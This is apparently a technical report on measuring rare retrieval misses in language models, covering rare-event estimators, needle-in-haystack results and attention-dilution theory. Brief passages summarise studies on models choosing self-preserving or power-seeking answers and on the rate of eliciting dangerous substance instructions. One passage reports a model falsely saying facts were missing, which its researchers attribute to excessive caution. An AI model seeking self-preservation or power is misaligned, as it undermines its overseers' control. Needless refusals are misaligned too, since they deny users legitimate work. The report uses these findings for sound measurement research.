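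- **GLD** measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on ordinary inputs. It fits a curve based on the normal distribution to estimate how often the gap would close.

An importance sampling method had the lowest average error on all three models. This was ITGIS on the one-layer model and MHIS on the other two, though MHIS led only narrowly on the two-layer model. GLD was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target.

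This ranking depended on a correction that would be impossible in practice, when the true rates are unknown. Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, because methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which the error score is infinite.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without rescaling. It introduced a score that stays finite for estimates of zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. It also fixed a bug in QLD and added a new method, GA-AMLS. GA-AMLS starts with a set of the model's internal vectors, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round, so reaching a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

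The table gives average scores for the four-layer model. Lower is better, but scores in different columns are not comparable. The 2024 scores are from Wu and Hilton, and the 2026 scores are from Parulekar and Liu.

| Method | 2024, with rescaling | 2026, over- and underestimates penalized about equally | 2026, underestimates penalized more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
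| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GLD | 2.48 | not tested | not tested |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Without rescaling, importance sampling went from the best method to the worst. For the rarest targets, it often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero. QLD tends to overestimate, which is an advantage when underestimates do more harm than overestimates. GA-AMLS is less biased but occasionally underestimates severely.

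Even the true rates are uncertain for events this rare. An event with a rate of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its rate has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded targets with few hits, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD on the score that treats errors about equally.

QLD and GA-AMLS avoid the search for failing inputs, but they may count internal vectors that no text could produce. As with the overheated diodes, some of the failures may be impossible in normal use. All these tests used small models, random text and single-token outputs, so they give little indication of how accurate the methods would be for retrieval misses in a large model.

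### Changing the model and leaving the prompt alone

Importance sampling can also apply to a model's answers. Many systems choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They can calculate both probabilities because a model computes one for every token it writes.

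The weights can vary enormously if the two models behave very differently, which makes the estimate unreliable. One remedy is to let the altered model write only the first few tokens and have the original model finish the answer. The later tokens then have the same probability in both cases, so they don't affect the weight.

For retrieval misses, this approach would keep the prompt short and ordinary, avoiding the need to extrapolate from long prompts. It would be better suited to measuring how often a model misses than to explaining why, because the altered model may reach the same wrong answer as the original in a different way, even if the weights give the right overall rate.

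### Forecasting from a small sample of ordinary prompts

Even when a model answers correctly, we can learn something about its risk of answering wrongly. If a model gives the right deposit but had a 3% chance of writing something else, that prompt is riskier than one where the chance was one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

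They call the chance that a query produces a given behavior its *elicitation probability*, p, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score. Extending the line gives the expected score of the riskiest query in a larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts such a line for many distributions.

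Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability p is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. Then −log p is 6.9 for the 1-in-100 query and 4.6 for the 1-in-1,000 query, a drop of a third. If −log p keeps falling by a third each time queries become ten times rarer, it reaches 3.1 for 1 in 10,000 and 2.0 for 1 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 13%.

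Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The method also worked on less hostile prompts, where they forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question.

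A researcher could apply the same method to retrieval. One pass through the model gives the probability of the correct answer, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of any other output. That figure would include correct answers written differently, such as "€4,150" instead of "4,150 euros," so the prompt would have to specify an exact format.

The forecast assumes that the sample and the larger set come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to up to several hundred times more queries, but they did not test a change in the kind of query. A forecast for many more short prompts could therefore rest on a sample of short prompts, but not on a sample of long ones. Even with the right kind of prompt, a small sample can miss a cause of failure. If a fault affects one ordinary prompt in 100,000 and leaves no trace on the others, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance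 of missing it, and the forecast will then not include it.

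## How far do context length and needle position raise the miss rate?

In tests that report miss rates for both short and long prompts, the worst conditions raised the miss rate by a factor of about 2 to 40. None of these tests started from a rate close to one in 10,000, so the factor for misses that rare is unknown. Longer prompts usually produce more misses. The effect of needle position is harder to predict, because the worst position differs between models and can change as the prompt gets longer.

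### The U-shaped curve of 2023

The best-known result on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023; not the Liu of the flip-flop study). The researchers gave six models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt also contained 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer, and the others were those a search system ranked as most relevant among passages without it. The researchers varied the answer passage's position and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer.

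With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.8% when the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. The scores form a U when plotted against depth, and researchers call the dip *lost in the middle*. The score for the tenth position was slightly below the 56.1% the model got from memory, with no passages.

Even in 2023, some models had a much weaker U-shaped curve or none. Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% at every position tested. Meta's 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models had a U-shaped curve, while the 7-billion-parameter model did better only when the passage was near the end.

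These results also allow separate estimates of the effects of adding text and moving the needle. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was given only the passage with the answer, in prompts averaging 156 tokens, it missed 11.7% of the questions. Adding 19 passages after that one raised the miss rate to 24.2%, a factor of 2.1. Moving the answer to tenth place raised the rate to 46.2%, a further factor of 1.9, for an overall amplification factor of 3.9. The added passages were relevant to the question, so the first factor reflects competing text as well as length.

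The baseline miss rate of 11.7% probably counts some correct answers as misses, because the scoring looked for particular wordings. If half of those misses were correct answers in other words, and the same number were wrongly scored in the long prompts, the true miss rate would rise by a factor of about 6.9. Retrieval failures can also be scored as correct, because a model that overlooks the passage may still know the answer.

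Liu, Lin and colleagues avoided both problems in a second test. The prompt was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random codes, and the model had to return the partner of a given code. Both Claude models were nearly perfect at every length. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window got only 45.6% right when the matching pair was at the worst position in the 300-pair list, which is about 15,000 tokens long.

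The same model made no errors with 300 pairs when the researchers put the request both before and after the list. They used 500 prompts for each list length, so its miss rate was probably below 0.6%. Asking only at the end therefore made the miss rate at the worst position at least 90 times higher, a far larger increase than length or depth caused in the Wikipedia test. But repeating the question made little difference in that test.

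On code lists with 140 pairs and the target near the start, LongChat-13B tended to write a program for finding the code instead of giving the code. A researcher who checked only whether the right code appeared would count these answers as retrieval misses, even though they were not lookup errors.

### The worst depth depends on the model and the length

Later studies found that accuracy varied with position in other ways. In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 59 models at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens and placed answer passages at six evenly spaced depths. In long inputs, accuracy was sometimes lower at the start than in the middle.

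In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest that the effect of needle position depends on how full the context window is. An 8,000-token prompt fills the window of Llama 3 70B but only about 6% of the window of Llama 3.1 70B. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put a short passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They asked yes-or-no questions, some about facts stated in the passage and some that required an inference from those facts.

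To measure the dip, the researchers added the gap between start and middle accuracy to the gap between end and middle accuracy. They set the result to zero unless the middle was worse than both ends. For example, scores of 90% at the start, 80% in the middle and 95% at the end give a dip of 25 points.

For stated facts, the average dip in accuracy at the middle of the prompt was largest when the prompt filled about 38% of the window, and it shrank sharply once the prompt filled more than half. Accuracy held up at the end but fell at the start to the level of the middle or below, so in a nearly full window these models tended to do best on facts near the end and worst on facts near the start. A researcher looking for misses would put the needle in the middle of a prompt that fills a third of the window, but at the start of one that fills all of it.

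The 2023 results do not fit this account well. A prompt with 20 Wikipedia passages filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window but 18% of the 16,000-token version's window. Yet the two versions scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other at every position, and both did best at the start. The share of the window that a prompt fills may matter for some models, but it can't alone determine the curve.

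As in the flip-flop task, a model can guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question after a failed lookup, so an error rate of 10% may reflect failed lookups on about 20% of prompts.

Commercial models differ as much as open ones. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) added invented facts to text from Balzac's novels and tested four models at ten depths and ten lengths, from 10% to 100% of each model's context window. The table shows accuracy on stated facts, averaged over all depths, and the pattern by depth.

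| Model | Average over all lengths | Full window | Pattern by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% | 99% | nearly flat |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% | 99% | nearly flat |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% | 89% | sharp drop at 50% depth |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 68% | U-shaped on questions that required inference |

GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the needle was at 50% depth. If that figure is for stated facts under the standard prompt, the miss rate was about 20% at that depth and averaged a little under 2% at the other nine. Moving the needle to 50% depth would then have raised the miss rate about elevenfold without adding any tokens.

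The evidence for this drop is weak, though. The researchers put all the facts in one paragraph and ran one standard prompt for each combination of length and depth, so only ten prompts had the paragraph at 50% depth. If the model missed the whole paragraph in two of those prompts, that would account for the entire drop.

The effect of length also varied by model. GPT-5 mini missed 11% of the stated facts when the window was full, compared with an average of 2.8% at the nine shorter lengths, a factor of about 4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 32% and 20%, a factor of 1.6. Gemini missed slightly fewer facts when the window was full than at the shorter lengths. These ratios aren't amplification factors, because even the shortest prompts filled a tenth of the window, or 100,000 tokens for Gemini.

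In another test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili placed ten facts in a full-length prompt. GPT-5 mini got all ten right when most were near the ends and none when they clustered in the middle. Each arrangement was tested with only one prompt, and all ten answers to that prompt came from a single response. The researchers report that a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 times, but their calculation treats the ten answers as independent.

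An instruction can also raise the miss rate. GPT-5 mini's miss rate in a full context window rose from 11% to 28% when the researchers told it not to make anything up and to say so if the text did not mention the information. They attribute the increase to excessive caution. When a model wrongly says a fact is missing, that counts as a retrieval miss, but it may have a different cause from a wrong date or name, so it is worth counting separately.

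### Smaller needles and less obvious questions

In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the needle. For biomedical questions, the smallest needle was a sentence stating the answer. The largest also included a database query and the rows it returned. They placed each needle among about 20,000 tokens of related documents that did not contain the answer.

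Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 96% of the questions correctly when the context contained only the needle, whether the needle was small or large. When the context also included other documents, its average accuracy fell to 48% with the small needle and 73% with the large one. Its miss rate therefore rose from 4% to 52% with the small needle, an amplification factor of 13, and to 27% with the large one, a factor of about 7.

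Position also mattered more with the small needle. Gemini's accuracy fell from 94% when the small needle was at the start to 33% when it was near the end. With the large needle, accuracy fell from 84% to 65%. This decline differs from a U-shaped curve and from the advantage for late text that Veseli and colleagues found in full context windows. Accuracy was also higher for early needles with other models and in other subjects, although position mattered less for general-knowledge questions.

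On mathematics problems, Gemini still did better with the large needle when the surrounding text grew from about 25,000 to 75,000 tokens.

In the biomedical example that Bianchi and colleagues give, the needles differ in repetition as well as size. The location of a genetic variant appears three times in the large needle and once in the small one, so some of the large needle's benefit may come from repetition. Either way, a short fact that appears only once should produce more misses than a longer passage that repeats it.

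Misses also become more common when the question and the needle have few words in common. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) built the *NoLiMa* test around such pairs. In one pair, the needle is the statement that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model can't find the needle by matching words, so it has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

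On *NoLiMa*, GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, so its error rate rose about 43-fold, from 0.7% to 30.3%. Most of the other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores at that length. The needle's position had a less consistent effect. Veseli and colleagues note that scores dipped for needles in the middle of the text at only one of the many lengths tested.

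These errors are not strictly retrieval misses. The prompt never states who has been to Dresden, so a model could find the right sentence and still fail to make the connection. Veseli and colleagues' paired questions suggest that this happens often. When a model correctly answered the question about a stated fact, it still got the matching inference question wrong 18% to 28% of the time, depending on the model. Inference questions therefore produce more errors, but researchers have to separate failures to find a fact from failures to use it.

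The software company Chroma reported a similar pattern in *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. The models also did better with extracts of about 300 tokens, containing only the relevant parts of a chat history, than with the full histories, which averaged about 113,000 tokens. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant text to put in a prompt, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly.

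### Which tests still produce misses in late 2026?

The simplest needle tests no longer distinguish between leading models. Yen and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the models they tested had perfect scores. Developers now report results on harder tests, in which the prompt contains several similar items.

One of these is OpenAI's MRCR v2. As *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) explains, the prompt contains several requests in the same format, each with its response, within a lot of other text. The model must reproduce the response to one of these requests, such as the third. In the eight-needle version, the other seven responses are *competitors*, meaning text that resembles the needle.

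OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives eight-needle scores for two ranges of length:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

If all the lost points came from misses, GPT-5.6 Sol's miss rate roughly tripled between the two ranges, from 8.5% to 26.2%, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from zero to 3.7%. Lost points measure misses only approximately, because the scoring gives partial credit for a response that resembles the right one. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across reasoning effort levels, so errors may be more common at other levels.

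A model can also appear reliable because its window ends before its accuracy starts to fall. GPT-5.2 accepted at most 256,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that the decline beyond that length became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to 1 million tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes no long-context retrieval test among its published benchmarks. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, scored 97.5 out of 100 at 1 million tokens on one version of GraphWalks. The prompt in GraphWalks is a long list of links between points in a network, and in this version the model has to list every point that links directly to a given point.

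In the other version, the model has to follow links outward from a starting point. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million. Errors still occur in both versions, but each answer depends on many lookups, and in the second version one mistake can lead to others, so the scores don't give a miss rate for single facts.

### How large are the amplification factors?

The table compares miss rates on longer prompts with miss rates on short prompts that contained only the needle or little else. The short-prompt rate stands in for the natural miss rate.

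| Model and test | Short prompt | Under stress | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-1.3, 30 Wikipedia passages, worst position | 23.9% | 45.2% | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 20 Wikipedia passages, worst position | 11.7% | 46.2% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, large biomedical needle, average position | 4% | 27% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, small biomedical needle, average position | 2% | 26% | 13 |
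| Gemini 2.0 Flash, small biomedical needle, near the end | 4% | 67% | 17 |
| GPT-4o, *NoLiMa*, 32,000 tokens | 0.7% | 30.3% | 43 |
| GPT-4o, large biomedical needle, average position | 0% | 2% | undefined |
| Llama 3.1 405B, large biomedical needle, average position | 0% | 8% | undefined |

The factors are generally larger where the short-prompt rate is lower, partly because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. A short-prompt rate of 11.7% limits the factor to 8.5, while a rate of 0.7% allows a factor of up to 143. The pattern in the table therefore isn't good evidence that stress multiplies rare misses more than common ones.

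When a model makes no errors on short prompts, the factor by which long prompts raise its miss rate is undefined, and the data give only a lower bound. In Veseli and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered all 100 unpadded questions about stated facts in three of the four datasets. If long prompts then produced a miss rate of 10% on one of these datasets, the lower bound on the factor would be only about 3.3.

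A high miss rate also doesn't guarantee that misses take little computation to collect. GPT-3.5-Turbo processed about 1,300 tokens per miss when the prompt contained only the answer passage. With 20 passages and the answer in tenth place, it processed about 6,400, because prompt length had grown much faster than the miss rate. Moving the answer from first to tenth place among 20 passages did save computation, cutting the tokens per miss from about 12,200 to about 6,400.

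Finding a miss can cost much more with the strongest models. If GPT-6 Astra fully missed 3.7% of MRCR prompts averaging 750,000 tokens, finding each miss would take about 27 prompts, or 20 million tokens, and cost about $200 at OpenAI's standard price of $10 per million input tokens. A model that missed one in 10,000 ordinary prompts of 1,000 tokens would produce one miss per 10 million tokens, at half the cost.

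## What is attention dilution, and what does it predict?

Attention dilution occurs because every token a head can attend to adds to the total that softmax divides by. Adding text therefore lowers the needle's share of attention even if its score stays the same. This also happens in short prompts, though less strongly, which makes dilution the leading candidate for a shared cause of natural and amplified misses.

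### How filler takes weight from the needle

The share of a head's weight that falls on the needle's tokens is the *attention mass* on the needle. The *margin* is the needle's score minus the score of a competing token. Suppose the needle is a single token with score s, and the prompt also contains N tokens of *neutral filler*, text that resembles neither the needle nor the question. If every filler token has a score of s − m, the mass on the needle is

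a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + N × exp(s − m)) = 1 / (1 + N × exp(−m))

The score s cancels out, so only the margin and the number of filler tokens matter. With a margin of 8, each filler token adds about 0.000335 to the denominator. A thousand filler tokens add 0.335, which leaves the needle with about 0.75 of the weight, and 32,000 leave it with about 0.09.

The needle has half the weight when N equals exp(m), or about 2,980 tokens for a margin of 8. Each extra unit of margin makes this length about 2.7 times longer. To keep 0.75 of the weight as the filler grows from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the needle would need a margin of about 11.5.

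A *rival* is a competitor that contains a different answer to the same question, such as an earlier draft of the lease with a different deposit amount. A rival token with the same score as the needle adds 1 to the denominator, as much as 2,980 filler tokens add together.

| Filler tokens (margin 8) | Mass on the needle | With one equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
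| 8,000 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 32,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The rival takes the most attention weight in short prompts. In long prompts, the filler takes most of the weight, but the head still passes on as much of the wrong answer as of the right one.

A margin of 8 is realistic. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured margins on the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 higher than a filler sentence about green grass and blue sky. By the formula, such a head would lose half its weight to filler at between 1,100 and 22,000 tokens. Wikipedia passages that were on the topic of the question but didn't contain the answer scored only 2 to 3 lower than the passage that did. A token that scores 2.5 lower takes as much weight as about 245 tokens that score 8 lower.

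These margins are averages, but individual filler tokens vary. If each filler token i has its own margin mᵢ, the needle's attention mass is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), and the few tokens with scores closest to the needle's contribute most of the sum. Among 1,000 filler tokens, ten with a margin of 3 would take more attention than the other 990 with a margin of 8. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) therefore counts the tokens within a given distance of the top score. This count predicts whether a head's attention is concentrated or spread out, both in theory and in trained models.

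Needles usually have several tokens. If k tokens all have the needle's score, the mass is 1 / (1 + (N/k) × exp(−m)), so doubling both the needle and the filler leaves the mass unchanged. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of models that screen text for unsafe content, gives some support for this. As prompts grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens with harmless filler, the average mass on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage, the mass was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250.

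### A narrow and a wide meaning

*FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to mean the neglect of relevant text because the model favors certain positions. One cause is a general preference for the start and end of the prompt. The other is the *attention sink*, a token, usually one of the first in the prompt, that absorbs a head's surplus attention weight. In one 4,096-token example from a model the researchers had fine-tuned in the standard way, five tokens received 30.1% of the attention, while the instructions, user messages and tool results together received 13.5%.

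This report uses "dilution" in the narrow sense, in which the needle loses weight because other tokens add to the denominator. A sink also adds to the denominator, but the amount is roughly fixed and doesn't grow with the filler. Suppose a sink adds 9 times the needle's weight. With a margin of 8, the needle's mass is then about 0.10 with 1,000 filler tokens and 0.05 with 32,000. Without the sink, the mass would start much higher and fall ninefold. Low mass on the needle is therefore weak evidence of dilution in the narrow sense, and a mass that falls as filler is added is better evidence.

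### Why every softmax head eventually spreads out

A head could avoid dilution if its margin kept growing with the prompt. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, calculate how large the margin must be. In a prompt of T tokens, a margin of at least ln(9 × (T − 1)) over every other token guarantees the needle at least 90% of the weight. This threshold grows slowly but without limit, from 9.1 at 1,000 tokens to 13.7 at 100,000.

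Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the margin can't offset dilution indefinitely. In a prompt of n tokens, every token's weight lies between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n, where the *spread* δ is the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. The upper bound holds because the numerator of a token's weight is at most exp(highest score), while the denominator, which sums over all n tokens, is at least n × exp(lowest score). If the spread stays below a fixed limit as n grows, every weight shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/n.

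Their theorem shows that transformers have such a limit. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter the first layer lie in a bounded region. Attention takes weighted averages of vectors, which stay within the same bounds, and the layers between apply continuous functions, which map one bounded region to another. The queries and keys are therefore bounded at every layer, and so are the scores, which are their products, however long the prompt is. As a result, for any weight ε, however small, there is a prompt length beyond which no token gets more than ε. The theorem applies to heads that can attend to the whole prompt, because a head limited to the last 1,000 tokens never divides its weight among more than 1,000.

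This length depends on the spread, so the theorem alone doesn't determine whether it is 500 tokens or 500 billion. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread for Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. A head's spread determines the best case for a needle, in which every other token has the lowest score. The last column shows how many other tokens would reduce the needle to half the attention weight in that case.

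| Head | Spread | Tokens that take half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | about 300 |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | about 340 |
| Gemma 2B, largest spread | 14.78 | about 2.6 million |
| Gemma 7B, largest spread | 32.74 | over 100 trillion |

An average head in the 2B model could put at most 7% of its weight on one token of that file. The sharpest heads could keep their weight on a needle in a prompt longer than any current context window. Most heads do no lookup, so averages over all heads don't show where retrieval heads fall in this range. Llama's margins of 7 to 10 suggest that they fall somewhere in between. The spread is also an upper limit on the margin, so real heads lose weight on the needle at shorter context lengths than the table indicates.

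Veličković and colleagues also trained a model with one attention head, on sets of 5 to 16 items, to find the highest-ranked item and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 89.7% on sets of 128, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attention weights visibly spread out as the sets grew.

Dilution is probably only part of the reason. The ranks were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the top two items in larger sets were also closer in rank and harder to tell apart. The average gap between them is 1/(n + 1) for n items, or about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384.

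### When lower attention doesn't change the answer

Liu and colleagues prove a version of the same limit in their 2023 flip-flop study. Their Proposition 3 assumes that the vectors entering a head have length at most 1, and σ is the largest factor by which the head's combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector. Scores then lie between −σ and σ, so the margin is at most 2σ, and the largest weight in a string of T symbols is at most 1 / (1 + (T − 1) × exp(−2σ)). This is the dilution formula with the largest possible margin. For a head to keep 99% of the weight on one symbol in a string of 512, 2σ must be at least 10.8.

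But Liu and colleagues add that a diluted head can still give the right output. Training can make the matrix that produces value vectors output zeros for irrelevant tokens. If a needle has 0.09 of the attention weight and the filler's value vectors are all zero, the head outputs 0.09 times the needle's value vector. This output is short but points in the right direction, and a later step that rescales vectors to a standard length (*layer normalization*) can correct for the lost length.

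A rival is harder to discard than filler because its value vector carries the same kind of answer as the needle's. The ratio of the needle's weight to the rival's depends only on the difference between their scores, so a needle that scores 2 higher than a rival gets about 7.4 times its weight, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000. If the head discards the filler completely, adding more filler doesn't help the rival.

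In the flip-flop task, the ignored bits are filler, and the older writes can compete with the latest one for attention. An ordinary string has about 26 writes, a dense one about 115 and a sparse one only three or four. If a head discarded all ignored bits, its attention would be more diluted on dense strings than in training, but less diluted on sparse ones. Liu and colleagues suggest dilution as a possible cause of the errors on dense strings. It could explain the errors on sparse strings only if the head discards the ignored bits imperfectly.

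Layer normalization may also restore less than this argument implies. Most transformers add a head's output to a running vector that holds everything else the model has computed at that position, and normalization rescales the whole sum. If the needle's contribution shrinks to a tenth of its original size, normalization does not make it any larger relative to the rest.

At least one model retains competing text in its attention output. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the identifying code of the document that answers a query. On a set of web search questions, it was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens) and 0.2% of the time with 10,000 (about a million tokens). As the collection grew, the right document's share of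 one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the overall size of the output barely changed, so material from the other documents had taken its place. Many of those documents closely resembled the right one, which made them competitors rather than neutral filler.

### When a competitor outscores the needle

In all the examples so far, the needle has the highest score, or ties for it, and loses weight to the other tokens combined. It can also lose weight to a single token that scores higher. More text makes this more likely, because the highest of 10,000 random scores is usually greater than the highest of 100.

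Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this idea into a theorem. They make these assumptions:

- The needle's score is at most γ.
- N competitors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- If the mass on the needle is below a threshold ρ, the model answers correctly with probability at most a₀, for example by guessing.

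Accuracy is then at most

a₀ + (1 − a₀) × Φ(b/σ)^N, where b = γ + ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The full theorem also includes the softmax temperature, which is set to 1 here. The proof uses only the highest-scoring competitor, because a single competitor scoring b or more is enough to reduce the mass on the needle to ρ or lower. The chance that none of the N competitors scores that high is Φ(b/σ)^N, which shrinks toward zero as N grows. To keep accuracy high, the needle's score must grow roughly as fast as σ√(2 ln N).

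For example, suppose the needle scores 4, the competitors' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is one half, and the chance of a lucky guess is zero. By the theorem, accuracy can then be at most 97% with 1,000 competitors and 36% with 32,000.

Those are upper limits, and cumulative dilution would weaken retrieval much sooner in this example. The exponentials of 1,000 such scores add up to about 1,650 on average, compared with exp(4), or about 55, for the needle. The needle therefore gets only about 3% of the weight, although there is a 97% chance that it still has the highest score. To keep half the weight, it would need a score of about 7.4. Ghaffari and colleagues describe the growing denominator as a second route to failure, which their theorem does not cover. If the competitors' scores varied much more widely, a few high scores would make up most of the total, and the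 two routes would be nearly the same.

The assumptions about scores also affect how much sharper attention must become in longer prompts. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) notes that some theories require scores to grow with the logarithm of the length, while others, which assume normally distributed quantities, require them to grow only with the square root of that logarithm.

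Ghaffari and colleagues tested their prediction on GPT-4o. They hid a fact among sentences from an old novel, added several decoy sentences that gave other values in the same wording, and ran ten trials at each of four context lengths.

| Surrounding sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 |
| 300 | 8 of 10 |
| 500 | 8 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 8 of 10 |

All six wrong answers were decoy values. We would expect this if competitors outscored the needle, but a model that gave two answers equal weight would also sometimes pick the decoy, so we can't tell from the wrong answers which of the two happened.

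The test provides little evidence that length matters. Even if the miss rate were the same at all four lengths, there would be about a 15% chance that none of the six misses came from the shortest prompts. Accuracy also stayed at 80% as the passage more than tripled in length, whereas the theorem predicts that it should keep falling toward the accuracy of guessing. The fitted curve levels off at 78%, but a model guessing between the true value and several decoys should do far worse. Most of the added sentences were ordinary prose from the novel, which may hardly compete with the needle for attention.

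The researchers checked their assumption about scores in two open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, using the logarithm of the attention on each sentence. The values did not follow a normal distribution. In Llama, the highest value among 20 to 100 sentences was still within 7% of the predicted √(2 ln N) standard deviations. In Gemma, the highest value was close to the prediction with 20 and 100 sentences but about 50% above it with 50. The theorem roughly predicts how fast the best competitor improves, but it does not give a reliable miss rate.

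Gollapudi and colleagues' model shows signs of both routes. They checked which document each attention head scored highest. At every collection size, individual heads ranked the right document first more often than the model output its code, so in some failures a head ranked the right document first but the model did not use it, as cumulative dilution predicts. The heads' rankings also got worse as the collection grew, so competitors were increasingly outscoring the right document.

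### What dilution predicts about misses

If dilution causes misses, they should depend on how much attention the needle receives, not on context length itself. Padding a prompt should do little harm if the padding gets very low attention scores or if the needle is lengthened along with it. A single distractor in a short prompt can take as much attention weight as thousands of tokens of filler. Repeating the fact should reduce misses at any length. Bianchi and colleagues found that models did better with longer needles, which fits this account.

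The formula also predicts that the first few competitors reduce the needle's weight the most. In a prompt with 32,000 filler tokens at a margin of 8, the needle gets 0.085 of the attention weight. Replacing 1% of the filler with text that trails the needle's score by only 2.5 cuts this to about 0.026. Replacing another 9% cuts it to about 0.004, a much smaller loss in absolute terms.

Writing out reasoning before the answer should help only if at least one of the new tokens puts enough attention on the needle to retrieve it. Bansal and colleagues prove that the needle's contribution to a head's output at any new token is limited by the attention mass on the needle at that token. They also asked Qwen3 models to find a bug in code or an error in a transaction log. Reasoning improved accuracy in short prompts, but the benefit nearly disappeared in long ones. The surrounding code and transactions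 resembled the needles in form, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of neutral filler.

#### A sharper softmax should help if the needle leads

Sharpening attention by multiplying all scores by the same factor also multiplies the needle's margin over the filler. With 32,000 filler tokens, a factor of 1.5 raises a margin of 8 to 12 and the needle's attention mass from 0.09 to about 0.84. But if a competitor scores 1 higher than the needle, the same factor raises the competitor's weight from 2.7 to 4.5 times the needle's. Sharpening should therefore fix misses caused by cumulative dilution but not those in which a competitor outscores the needle.

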